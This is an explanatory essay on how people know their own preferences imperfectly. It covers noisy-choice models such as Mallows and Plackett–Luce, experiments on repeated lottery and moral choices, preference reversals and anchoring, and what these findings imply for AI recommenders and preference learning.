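# Noisy and incomplete human preferences, and what they mean for AI recommendation

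## What does it mean to know your own preferences only imperfectly?

People often know their own preferences only in part. Someone who chooses twice between the same two films may choose differently the second time, and someone weighing two careers may think neither is better, yet not consider them equally good. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied such cases for most of a century, largely to work out how well a choice shows what a person wants. The question now also matters in practice, because search engines, recommender systems and chatbots narrow people's options, and the right way to do this depends on what kind of trouble people have in knowing what they like.

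Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. Alice can take one of three routes, x₁, x₂ or x₃. For her, x₁ is the best and x₃ the worst. She ranks the routes correctly nine times in ten, but one time in ten she puts x₂ above x₁. When she chooses among all three, she therefore takes the best route 90% of the time. If a map app shows her only x₁ and x₃, she takes the best route every time, because she never mistakes x₃ for the better of those two.

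Oddly, Alice does better when the app hides her second-best route. If the app had shown x₁ and x₂, she would still be at 90%, and if it had shown x₂ and x₃, she could not have picked the best route at all. The example is somewhat contrived, since Alice can make only one kind of mistake and only the best route has any value to her, but it contains all the parts of the problem. The true ranking is the order of how good the options actually are for Alice. The assistant is an algorithm that recommends options to a person or acts for them. This one is a curator, because it cuts many options down to a few and leaves the final choice to her. The options it shows are the menu, and k is the number of options on it, here 2.

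### Preference, utility and two axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Alice prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it involves two things. "Alice likes X" is not a preference in this sense because it involves only one.

Logicians usually start from the relation "at least as good as" and build the rest out of it. Alice prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y for her and Y is not at least as good as X. She is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. Two further properties do most of the work in economics:

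- **Completeness:** for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Alice either prefers one of them or is indifferent, and no other answer is possible.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

A utility function assigns numbers to the options so that a preferred option always gets the higher number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive, a standard theorem that the course notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* set out. The numbers need not mean anything beyond their order, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent Alice's ranking of the routes as well as 300, 2 and 1 do. Comparing the gaps, such as whether x₁ beats x₂ by more than x₂ beats x₃, requires a stronger kind of utility, which theorists usually derive from preferences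 between lotteries over the options.

The classic argument that preferences should be transitive concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She then has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can begin again.

Actual people's preferences may not be complete or transitive. A shopper who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four, and may never have done so. Transitivity can fail simply because people can't taste very small differences. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefer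 the first cup to the last.

On any one morning, Alice satisfies both axioms, because her true ranking and each of the faulty rankings she sometimes consults are complete and transitive. The inconsistency shows up only when somebody compares her choices across mornings.

### Four conditions that look alike

Alice has noisy access to her own preferences. She has a settled ranking, but each time she chooses, she acts on a version of it with random errors. Song and colleagues suggest that this may be because she has imperfect information about how the options will turn out. Whatever the cause, there is a fact about which route is best for her, and she sometimes fails to recognise it.

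Another person may have no ranking of some pairs of options, which makes her preferences incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. In the first, reflection or more facts would lead her to exactly one ranking, so she was only ignorant of her preference. In the second, she could rank the pair in several ways, and nothing determines which. In the third, she cannot rank the pair. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

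Incomplete preferences are easy to mistake for noisy ones when people are forced to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a perfectly rational person who values options on two scales with no fixed exchange rate between them. If an interviewer repeatedly forces her to pick, she weighs the scales slightly differently each time, so her answers change. To an observer who assumes she has one scale, she appears to make random errors. They distinguish this from limited discernment, where a person has a single scale but cannot tell two options apart because their values are too close. In that case one option may be better without her being able to detect it, whereas in the two-scale case neither option is better overall.

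People also have tastes they have yet to learn. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes someone organising a desk, who tries one arrangement after another to see what works. The arrangement that would suit her best may be one she has not tried yet. Her mistakes depend on her history, whereas Alice's error on Monday has no bearing on her error on Tuesday. If she tried a good arrangement once on a bad day and dropped it, she may go on avoiding it for years. Chan and colleagues call such errors "stateful and self-reinforcing".

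The last condition, and the most unsettling for anyone who wants to build an assistant, is that some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews two decades of research in which people gave systematically different answers to logically equivalent questions. He reports the view that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences also shifted while they were making a single decision, and that the shift wore off within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The shift seems to have served that one decision more than it revealed people's tastes.

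Suppose an interviewer puts the same choice to each of these four people a hundred times. The person with noisy access gives answers that vary around one favourite, by as much at the end as at the beginning. The person still learning answers differently early and late, and she may settle on a favourite that isn't the best. The person who constructs her preferences changes her answer when the interviewer changes the wording, even if she is quite steady under any one wording. The person with incomplete preferences can give answers that vary much like those of the person with noisy access, but choosing one option most of the time would not show that she considers it better. Nobody's record would be this clean, and a real person can be in all four conditions at once about different things. How much people do vary on repeated questions has to be measured.

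These conditions call for different help. Alice does better with a shorter menu, but the person at the desk might do worse with one, since she will never learn about an arrangement that nobody shows her. Someone without a ranking may have no favourite for a menu to lead her to.

*Vision* (2026), which concerns assistants that act without waiting for instructions, distinguishes uncertainty caused by knowing too little about the user from variability in the user's own behaviour. It suggests that if ambiguity persists after long observation, a future assistant might conclude that no single stable preference exists and stop looking for one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that when estimates of someone's preferences are uncertain, conflicted or unstable, pursuing the estimated goal directly is ill-posed, and the system should keep the person's future options open instead. That seems right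 for the person at the desk but too cautious for Alice, because her preferences are stable and taking an option away helped her.

### What preference learning usually assumes

Most software that learns preferences from behaviour makes a simpler assumption than any of these. Chan and colleagues describe it as people being noisily optimal with respect to stationary preferences. This means that a person knows the value of every option, those values do not change, and her only error is to pick the wrong option with some small probability.

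If we assume that the option a person picks most often is also the best one, an assistant can count her picks and choose the most frequent. Chan and colleagues prove that this assistant's expected total loss stays finite, however long it runs. They also prove that when the person is still learning, she and the assistant can, in some cases, reinforce each other's choices and settle permanently on an inferior option.

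Benavoli and colleagues note that in a standard assistance game, a formal model in which a robot tries to serve a human, the two share one utility function, which only the human knows and the robot has to learn. Research on voting and on serving users with diverse values also often assumes that people know their preferences and can report them faithfully. Song and colleagues think that assumption is fairly reasonable for political opinions but much less so for films, emails or code.

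Noisy access means that a person sometimes misjudges which option she prefers, while noisy optimality means that she knows but sometimes errs when choosing. Both can produce the same record of choices, and no number of observed choices will distinguish them. They differ in what other evidence an assistant can trust. If Alice errs only when she acts, an assistant could ask her which route is best and take her answer as true. If she has noisy access, her answer is subject to the same kind of error as her choice.

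### The Mallows model

To say anything exact about Alice, one needs a rule for how likely each faulty ranking is. The rule that Song and colleagues lean on most comes from a 1957 paper by Mallows. Start with the true ranking and count the pairs of items that some other ranking puts in the wrong order. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, who used the model before Song and colleagues did, describe this count as roughly the number of "pairwise errors". Statisticians call it the Kendall tau distance. Writing it d, the probability that the person consults a given ranking is

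P(ranking) = exp(−φ × d) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−φ × d) over all possible rankings, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number φ is the accuracy parameter. Each additional wrongly ordered pair multiplies the probability by the same factor, exp(−φ). At φ = 0 all rankings are equally likely and the person is guessing. As φ grows, the draws cluster more and more tightly around the true ranking.

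With three items there are six rankings. Setting φ = 1 makes the factor about 0.368 and Z about 2.056, which gives the following.

| Ranking the person consults | Pairs in the wrong order | exp(−d) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (true ranking) | 0 | 1.000 | 48.6% |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
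| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 3 | 0.050 | 2.4% |

This person sees the whole ranking correctly a little less than half the time. She identifies the best item, which is usually what matters, 66.5% of the time (the top two rows, where x₁ comes first). She puts x₁ above x₂ in 73.1% of draws, and x₂ above x₃ equally often. The two ends of the list are easier to tell apart, and she orders x₁ and x₃ correctly 84.4% of the time.

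She is much noisier than Alice in the route example. At φ = 2, the best item would come first in 86.7% of draws, and matching Alice's 90% takes a φ of about 2.3. We can use that value to check roughly how much the benefit in the example depends on its contrived setup. A Mallows chooser with φ = 2.3, facing a menu of only x₁ and x₃, picks the best route about 98% of the time. Unlike the original Alice, she sometimes confuses the first route with the third, but most of the benefit remains. This check assumes that the menu contains x₁, so it doesn't cover a curator who mistakenly leaves the best item out.

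### Random utility and Plackett–Luce

The other common model, the random utility model, is older than the Mallows model and goes back to Thurstone in 1927. It starts with values rather than ranks. Each option has a true value v. When the person chooses, a random error is added to each value, and she ranks the options by the totals.

The modeller chooses the distribution of the error. Suppose it is Gaussian (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation σ, independent for each option. Then the person puts x₁ above x₂ with probability Φ((v₁ − v₂) / (√2 × σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two options have equal value, the person is equally likely to put either one first. When the gap is large compared with σ, the person almost always puts the better option first. Benavoli and colleagues read σ as a limit of discernment, the gap in value below which a person who has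 to choose will often choose wrongly.

If the error instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve, the formulas become much simpler and the result is known as the Plackett–Luce model. The person fills the first place in her ranking by drawing one item, each with probability proportional to exp(v/β). She removes that item, draws the second place from what remains by the same rule, and so on down the list. For three items, the probability of the true ranking is

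P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = [exp(v₁/β) / (exp(v₁/β) + exp(v₂/β) + exp(v₃/β))] × [exp(v₂/β) / (exp(v₂/β) + exp(v₃/β))]

Here β sets the size of the error, so a larger β means a noisier person, which is the opposite of how φ works. For any two items, the rule reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−(v₁ − v₂)/β)). If their values differ by 1, the person orders them correctly 73.1% of the time at β = 1 and 62.2% at β = 2.

In both models, swapping two correctly ordered items in a ranking produces a less likely ranking. Song and colleagues assume this property of every distribution they study. The models can be hard to tell apart when the values are evenly spaced. For example, with values of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the best item comes first in 66.5% of draws and the whole true ranking appears in 48.6%, the same percentages as in the Mallows table.

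The two models' predictions differ when the values are unevenly spaced. The next table shows how often a person orders each pair correctly, first under the Mallows model with φ = 1, then under Plackett–Luce with β = 1 and two sets of values.

| Pair | Mallows | Plackett–Luce, values 2, 1, 0 | Plackett–Luce, values 2, 1.8, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ above x₂ | 73.1% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| x₂ above x₃ | 73.1% | 73.1% | 85.8% |
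| x₁ above x₃ | 84.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The true ranking is the same in all three columns. In a random utility model, raising the value of x₂ from 1 to 1.8 makes it nearly indistinguishable from x₁ and easier to tell from x₃. In the Mallows model that change has no effect, because values do not enter the formula. Only distance in rank counts. If two items stand r places apart in the true ranking, and q is short for exp(−φ), the person orders them correctly with probability

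(r + 1) / (1 − q^(r+1)) − r / (1 − q^r)

At φ = 1, that gives 73.1% for neighbours, 84.4% for items two places apart and 91.7% for items three places apart. These percentages don't depend on the length of the list or the value of the items.

This is hard to believe as a description of how people choose. Suppose a diner likes two soups almost equally and is seriously allergic to the third dish on the menu. Under a Mallows model with φ = 1, she ranks the third dish above her second-favourite soup in 27% of draws, just as often as she swaps the two soups. Donahue and colleagues say they still work mainly with this model because it is easier to prove things about. They, like Song and colleagues, then run simulations with random utility to see whether their main results carry over.

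## How inconsistent are people when asked the same thing twice?

A simple way to measure noise is to ask someone the same question twice, some time apart. To keep people from just repeating an answer they remember, experimenters usually put other questions in between and don't say that any will be repeated. Tversky did this in 1969 with ten pairs of gambles, each shown twenty times, and many of his subjects changed their answers. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had subjects make the same 100 pairwise choices on two occasions and used the answers to compare theories of how people decide under risk.

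### Repeated choices between lotteries

Lotteries suit this work because an experimenter can state every payoff and probability exactly and pay people for what they choose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each. Ten pairs came up three times each, scattered over 40 rounds, and a fourth time with an extra option. The computer paid out one randomly chosen round, so that students had no reason to vary their answers to build a portfolio.

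In three of the pairs, one lottery paid at least as much as the other whatever happened. In three more, one lottery was clearly better for almost anyone. The remaining four were hard. In one of these, the first lottery had a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and a 25% chance of paying 77, while the second had an even chance of paying 16 or 94.

Ninety percent of the students contradicted themselves at least once, but far fewer did so on any single pair. Between 39% and 51% changed their answer on each hard pair, and no more than 6% did on each of the other six.

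In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in Zurich, where 103 students saw 37 pairs four times each in random order. 97% of the students changed an answer at least once, but in 81% of cases a student gave the same answer to a pair all four times. The share of people who ever change an answer is a poor measure of noise because it depends heavily on how many chances they get. We can calculate a better measure from the paper's published counts. Two of a student's four answers to the same pair, picked at random, differ about 10% of the time. About 6% of all answers differed from the one the student gave most often for that pair.

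The rates behind these averages vary widely. Students were inconsistent on about half of the hard pairs borrowed from Agranov and Ortoleva, and on 1.5% of the easy ones.

### Moral judgements over two weeks

Lottery experiments last about an hour, so people have little time to really change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed people for up to two weeks. They asked which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and described each patient by eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of the 1,227 who passed the attention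 checks.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were split more evenly. If everyone were equally inconsistent, a rate of 20% would mean that two answers to the same question differ 32% of the time. In the Mallows model, the 6% to 20% range corresponds to an accuracy parameter φ between about 1.4 and 2.8, assuming that each participant has a true ranking that stayed the same for two weeks and that the two patients are adjacent in it.

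Keswani and colleagues tried to check this. For each participant in each session, they fitted a statistical model that predicts her choices from the patients' features, in effect estimating how much weight she gave each feature. They then ran the models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond chance. They reasoned that noise would change single answers but not the weights, whereas a changed view would change the weights. They split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

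| | Steady weights | Shifting weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Unsteady answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

The people with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 55 people with steady weights but unsteady answers kept using many features in roughly the same way. They look most like people who have a settled view but make errors when they consult it. The 153 people in the last group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

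The method can't quite show that people in that last group were rethinking the ethics of transplants. Eight weights estimated from 60 answers are imprecise, and a participant who answers noisily will get different estimates each session even if her views never change. This would make the two measures correlate, and they did so strongly (0.65). Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that these people may just have been answering more randomly.

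Prediction errors give better evidence of real change. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for this group grew with the number of questions since training, and the increase was significant for three of the four training sessions. Constant random noise would make the model equally wrong on all later answers, but growing carelessness could produce the same pattern as real change. The stability score pools the two repetitions within a session with repetitions in different sessions. Comparing them would probably be more informative, because noise affects both and a changed view mostly affects repetitions in different sessions.

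Keswani and colleagues also argue that the instability is "not just 'random noise'", because it was greater for scenarios that people found difficult. This argument seems wrong, or at least hasty. A random utility model, which has only values and noise, also predicts that people will change their answers most often when the options are close in value.

Even a real change in a person's weights may not be one an assistant should follow. Someone who considers five features on Monday and two on Friday may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices rarely show which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them for weeks, and that people would also have to give their reasons.

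### Disagreeing with other people is not noise

The figures above all compare a person's answers with their own earlier answers. Data on agreement between people is easier to collect, but it doesn't measure this consistency, since two people who disagree about every film may each give the same answers when asked again.

Chatbot developers often show a user two answers to her prompt, let her click the better one, and train on her choice. They can check hired annotators for consistency by giving them the same comparison twice. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that this doesn't work with ordinary users, because platforms don't control what users ask and can't require them to judge anything again.

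Cai and Li's solution is to generate the two answers with different models, A and B, and see how closely each user follows the crowd. If the population as a whole prefers A's answer with probability μ, they assume that a given user prefers it with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where η, between 0 and 1, is her attentiveness. At η = 1 she favours A as often as everybody else does, and at η = 0 she is tossing a coin. A developer can then drop the labels of users with a low η.

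Suppose the population prefers A 70% of the time and one user prefers it 54% of the time. Her η is 0.2, which could mean that she chooses carelessly, or that she likes B's answers on the topics she asks about and might make every one of those choices again. Cai and Li report that filtering by η improves the trained model, which is plausible if many users click at random. But the filter also removes people with unusual tastes, and we can't know how many without repeating questions.

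### Is the variation a mistake?

If a person chooses jazz on seven evenings and folk on three, an assistant could conclude that the folk choices were mistakes or that she likes some variety. Her record fits both explanations, but what the assistant should do depends on why her choices vary.

One explanation is that people misread their own values. The drift diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, describes how this could work. A person choosing between p and q gathers evidence in small steps, starting from zero, and each step changes the total X as follows:

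X(t) = X(t − 1) + α × (u(p) − u(q)) + ε(t)

Here u is the value of an option, α sets how strongly the difference in value affects each step, and ε is random noise. She picks p once the total passes a threshold b, and q once it falls below −b. If the value difference adds 0.1 per step on average, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 10, she picks the better option roughly nine times in ten. If the options are half as far apart in value, she picks the better one about three times in four.

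The noise could also enter earlier, when people perceive the quantities themselves. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Khaw and others suggesting that this perception is imprecise, so 77 tokens may seem a slightly different amount each time. In either case, people should contradict themselves most when the options are close in value. To test this, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 separate choices, then used that estimate to value the lotteries in the 37 repeated pairs. The further apart in value the two lotteries in a pair were, the more consistently students chose between them (a correlation of 0.71 across pairs).

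The evidence a person gathers may come from memory. Suppose she judges a film by recalling three others at random and counting how many of them it beats. If it is better than 70% of the films she has seen, it will beat all three about 34% of the time, two of them 44% of the time, and one or none 22% of the time. Her verdict changes from day to day depending on which films she recalls, even though her opinion of each film stays fixed. Like other kinds of error, this should be worst for close options, but unlike them, it could be reduced by reminding her of more films.

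Agranov and Ortoleva think that people often vary their choices on purpose. Their main evidence comes from a later part of the same experiment, in which the students answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row, after being told that the questions would repeat. A person can hardly forget a question or change mood within seconds, yet 71% of the students switched at least once, almost always on hard pairs. They spent a median of seven seconds on a hard pair the first time and two seconds on each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

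When Agranov and Ortoleva afterwards asked 52 students why they had switched, 41 said they had done it deliberately, and none called it a mistake. One explained that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". Such explanations may be unreliable, since experiments on choice blindness have found people defending choices they never made. But 29% of the students had also given up a token at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them, which is hard to see as a mistake.

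In three short follow-ups, other students answered a single question, again three times in a row. When the stakes were ten times higher, 13 of 26 students switched answers. When choosing between payments at different dates, 16 of 47 switched, and when choosing how to divide money among three people, 24 of 57 switched.

In standard expected utility theory, a coin toss between two lotteries is worth the average of the two, so there is no reason to prefer it to the better one. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model in which a person has several scales for valuing money and judges each option by the scale that values it least. To simplify, suppose one lottery is worth 10 on her first scale and 2 on her second, and the other is worth 2 and 10. She then values each lottery at 2. A coin toss between them is worth 6 on both scales, so she prefers the toss. Like the person with incomplete preferences,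 she has more than one scale, and her switching is not a mistake.

#### The case against deliberate switching

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when an experimenter makes it obvious that they can. But they deny that this explains ordinary inconsistency, where the repeated questions are far apart and nobody has told participants about the repetition.

They first challenge the evidence from the hard and easy questions. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that closeness in value couldn't explain their results, because whether a question was hard predicted switching even after they controlled for the value gap. But the two lotteries in each hard pair differed by at most 7.25 tokens in expected value, while those in each easy pair differed by at least 15, so the hard questions were largely just the ones where the values were close. When a question is repeated back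 to back, the noise may differ each time, and telling people that they will be asked three times might suggest that they should vary their answers.

The most direct and probably most persuasive test would be to ask people what mixture they want and compare their answers with what they do.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran this test on the same 103 students. For each of the 37 pairs of lotteries, students picked an urn of four balls that set the odds of getting each lottery. All four balls could be for one lottery, or they could be split three to one or two to two. Students had already chosen between the same two lotteries four times, so their earlier choices could have matched any urn exactly. They picked a mixed urn in 945 cases, but their earlier choices had the same proportions in only 15% of these. In 61%, they had chosen the same lottery all four times.

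An exact match is a strict standard, because someone who mentally tosses a coin four times often won't get two heads. But independent tosses would still have produced an exact match about 40% of the time, and four identical answers only about 25% of the time. When students' earlier answers had varied, they asked for one lottery with certainty about half the time. They wanted some mixture the other half of the time, so a taste for variety may still explain part of the variation.

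People seem to waver when each option is better in some respect, not merely when the options are close in total value. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, no student wavered between a guaranteed 98 tokens and a guaranteed 103, a gap of 5, but 45% wavered on a hard pair with a gap of 5.5. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent switching and found that neither difficulty nor mental load explained it. The paper linked the switching to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) surveys evidence that people who like to randomise in one domain tend to do so in others, which suggests that the behaviour isn't only an effect of one experiment's instructions.

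Error seems to be the better explanation for most of the variation in people's answers when the questions are widely spaced, but deliberate switching seems to better explain much of the variation when people know that a question will be repeated. Many real choices are closer to the second case, such as choosing dinner when you know you will choose again tomorrow.

### What an assistant should do about it

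If the variation is error, an assistant can ask the same question several times and use the majority answer. If a person answers wrongly 20% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers will be wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%. Repeated questions may not be worth the person's trouble, because most errors occur between options that are nearly as good as each other, and correcting one of these gains little.

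If a person's judgements depend on which comparisons come to mind, an AI assistant could show them more comparisons. But whoever chooses those comparisons could also influence the person's judgements.

Going with the majority is a mistake for someone who wants variety. A listener who likes seven evenings of jazz and three of folk would get nothing but jazz. The assistant should keep the mixture if she wants one, which it can find out by asking her, as with the urns. It could also show her two conflicting answers and ask whether she would like to withdraw either. She would probably correct an answer she had given by mistake, but leave both alone if she wanted both.

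People's answers can also change because their beliefs do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied people who compare an AI agent's actions to train it, and found that they could shift these people's preferences by changing what they believed about the agent's abilities. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good choice only if the car drives perfectly, so a person's answer depends on how well they think it drives. A majority vote would mix answers based on true beliefs with answers based on false ones, so the assistant would do better to tell the person how well the car drives.

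### The limit on measured accuracy

Developers often test a recommender by hiding some of a user's ratings and seeing how well it predicts them. If the user wouldn't give the same ratings twice, even a perfect recommender will predict some of them wrongly. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users in a commercial film community, uses the term "magic barrier" for the lowest error that any algorithm can be expected to achieve.

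We can calculate the barrier if we assume that each rating is the user's true opinion plus an independent random error with variance s². The best possible recommender predicts her true opinion, so its average squared error against her recorded ratings is s². We can't observe her true opinion directly, but we can estimate s² by having her rate the same films twice. The difference between her two ratings of a film contains two errors and has variance 2s², so half the average squared difference estimates s².

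Suppose she rates 100 films a second time, giving 50 the same rating as before and changing the other 50 by one star. The average squared difference is 0.5, so s² is 0.25 and the barrier is half a star. If a test on a large set of her ratings puts a recommender's typical error at 0.45 stars, something is probably wrong with the test.

Inconsistency also limits how accurately a model can predict choices. If participants depart from their usual answer to a kidney scenario 20% of the time, a model that always predicts each person's usual answer will be right 80% of the time. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on a single person made more errors for the group with unsteady answers and shifting weights than for the steadiest group. In one case, the difference was 16 percentage points. If noise caused part of that gap, no algorithm could have closed it completely.

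Estimates of the barrier can be too low if users remember their first ratings and repeat them, or too high if their tastes have changed between ratings. An algorithm can also get below the barrier if the errors in people's ratings are predictable, for example if a user rates everything lower late at night. Predicting the effect of her tiredness improves the algorithm's score but doesn't help her find a better film.

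*Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* criticises research on rating noise for concentrating on accuracy, when a recommender should aim to give people a personalised experience. The objection is especially strong when people make mistakes. If Alice picks her second-best route by mistake, an accuracy measure scores a recommender that learned to copy her mistake above one that predicted the best route.

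## Is there a settled preference beneath the noise?

The Mallows and random utility models treat people's errors as random, so over enough answers they should cancel out and reveal the true ranking. But some experimenters have found errors that push most people's answers in the same direction when a question is asked in a certain way, and these don't cancel out. Psychologists in Slovic's tradition conclude that people in these experiments had no settled preference to report. Other researchers, mainly economists, think people do have one but need practice to find it.

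### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported the best-known case, the preference reversal, in 1968. It involves two bets. The P bet offers a good chance of a small prize, and the $ bet offers a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, gave 175 students a P bet with an 81% chance of £4 (£3.24 on average) and a $ bet with a 19% chance of £18 (£3.42 on average). Forty-nine students chose the P bet but set a higher first selling price for the $ bet, and only 10 did the opposite.

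Random error alone would produce some mismatches. Suppose each student has a true favourite, picks the wrong bet with probability e, and independently prices the wrong bet higher with the same probability. Then each kind of mismatch should occur in a share e × (1 − e) of the students, whichever bets they favour. The two kinds should therefore be about equally common, and a split of 49 to 10 is far too uneven for that. Pricing that was much noisier than choosing could produce an uneven split. If choices contained no errors, though, this split would require about five students in six to favour the P bet, but Loomes and colleagues mention that a high proportion chose the $ bet.

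Psychologists usually explain the pattern by the form of the question. Someone asked to name a sum of money pays more attention to the sums on offer, which favours the £18 prize. Loomes and colleagues add that a sensible price for the P bet can't exceed £4, so people have much more room to overprice the $ bet.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

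Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. The order of the published averages was also fairly stable across different kinds of goods. The keyboard had the highest average value in all five groups, and the better wine had a higher average than a design book in four of them.

The students may not have known what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues ran a test with something that has no market price. They played an unpleasant noise to 132 people and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. People who first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who first considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents. The gap did not close over nine trials, although both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer.

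In another experiment, people considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in rising or falling order. Everyone eventually saw the same three offers, but people who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the last noise, while those who started at 10 cents asked for 45. The first group asked for more even though its most recent offer was 10 cents and the other group's was 90. Ariely and colleagues infer that people give a largely arbitrary first answer and then keep their later answers consistent with it. Anyone who studied only the later answers would see an orderly set of prices and might mistake them for people's true values.

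All this weakens the case for a settled money value more than the case for a settled ranking, and the Mallows model requires only a ranking. In a version with longer noises, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average and people with low ones asked for $3.55. When they later ranked the noise among ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports cases where people had no prior sense of whether an experience they had just sampled was good or bad. If so, they could hardly have ranked it against doing nothing.

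The size of the anchoring effect is in doubt. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the results of such studies as inconsistent, although anchoring in factual estimates replicates well. The gap between $16 and $56 is probably unusually large.

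In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected one instead. People missed most of these swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness, and explained a choice they had not made. This is strong evidence that people invent reasons, but weaker evidence that they lacked a preference, because someone can lose track of which face she picked without having picked it at random.

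### The case for discovery

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice". Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but act on them badly when a task is unfamiliar and little depends on it. If so, their choices should become more consistent with experience and real incentives.

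One anomaly that fades with experience is that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, by a wider margin than standard theory allows. Among sports card traders, the most experienced showed the smallest gap, but perhaps consistent people are more likely to become traders. To address this, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, created the differences in experience himself in a field experiment. He concluded that market experience alone can eliminate the gap.

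Loomes and colleagues tested the gap between buying and selling prices and preference reversals on the same students. In groups of five or seven, the students bought and sold the two bets in auctions that ran for six rounds each, with the median bid or asking price setting the market price. By the sixth round, the gap between buying and selling prices in the market was no longer statistically significant, but the number of preference reversals had barely changed. Based on selling prices, the total rose from 59 to 61, although the split became less uneven, with 42 of the usual kind and 19 of the opposite kind. Based on buying prices, reversals of the usual kind rose from 39 to 41 and those of the opposite kind from 10 to 12.

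Markets may correct only the mistakes that cost money. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to someone who bids £5 for it. If the market price is £4, she buys it, pays £1 more than it is worth to her, and has reason to bid less next time. If the price is £6, she doesn't buy it and gets no sign that her bid was too high. So even if Plott is right, a market can settle on a sensible price while many of the people in it still don't know what the bet is worth to them.

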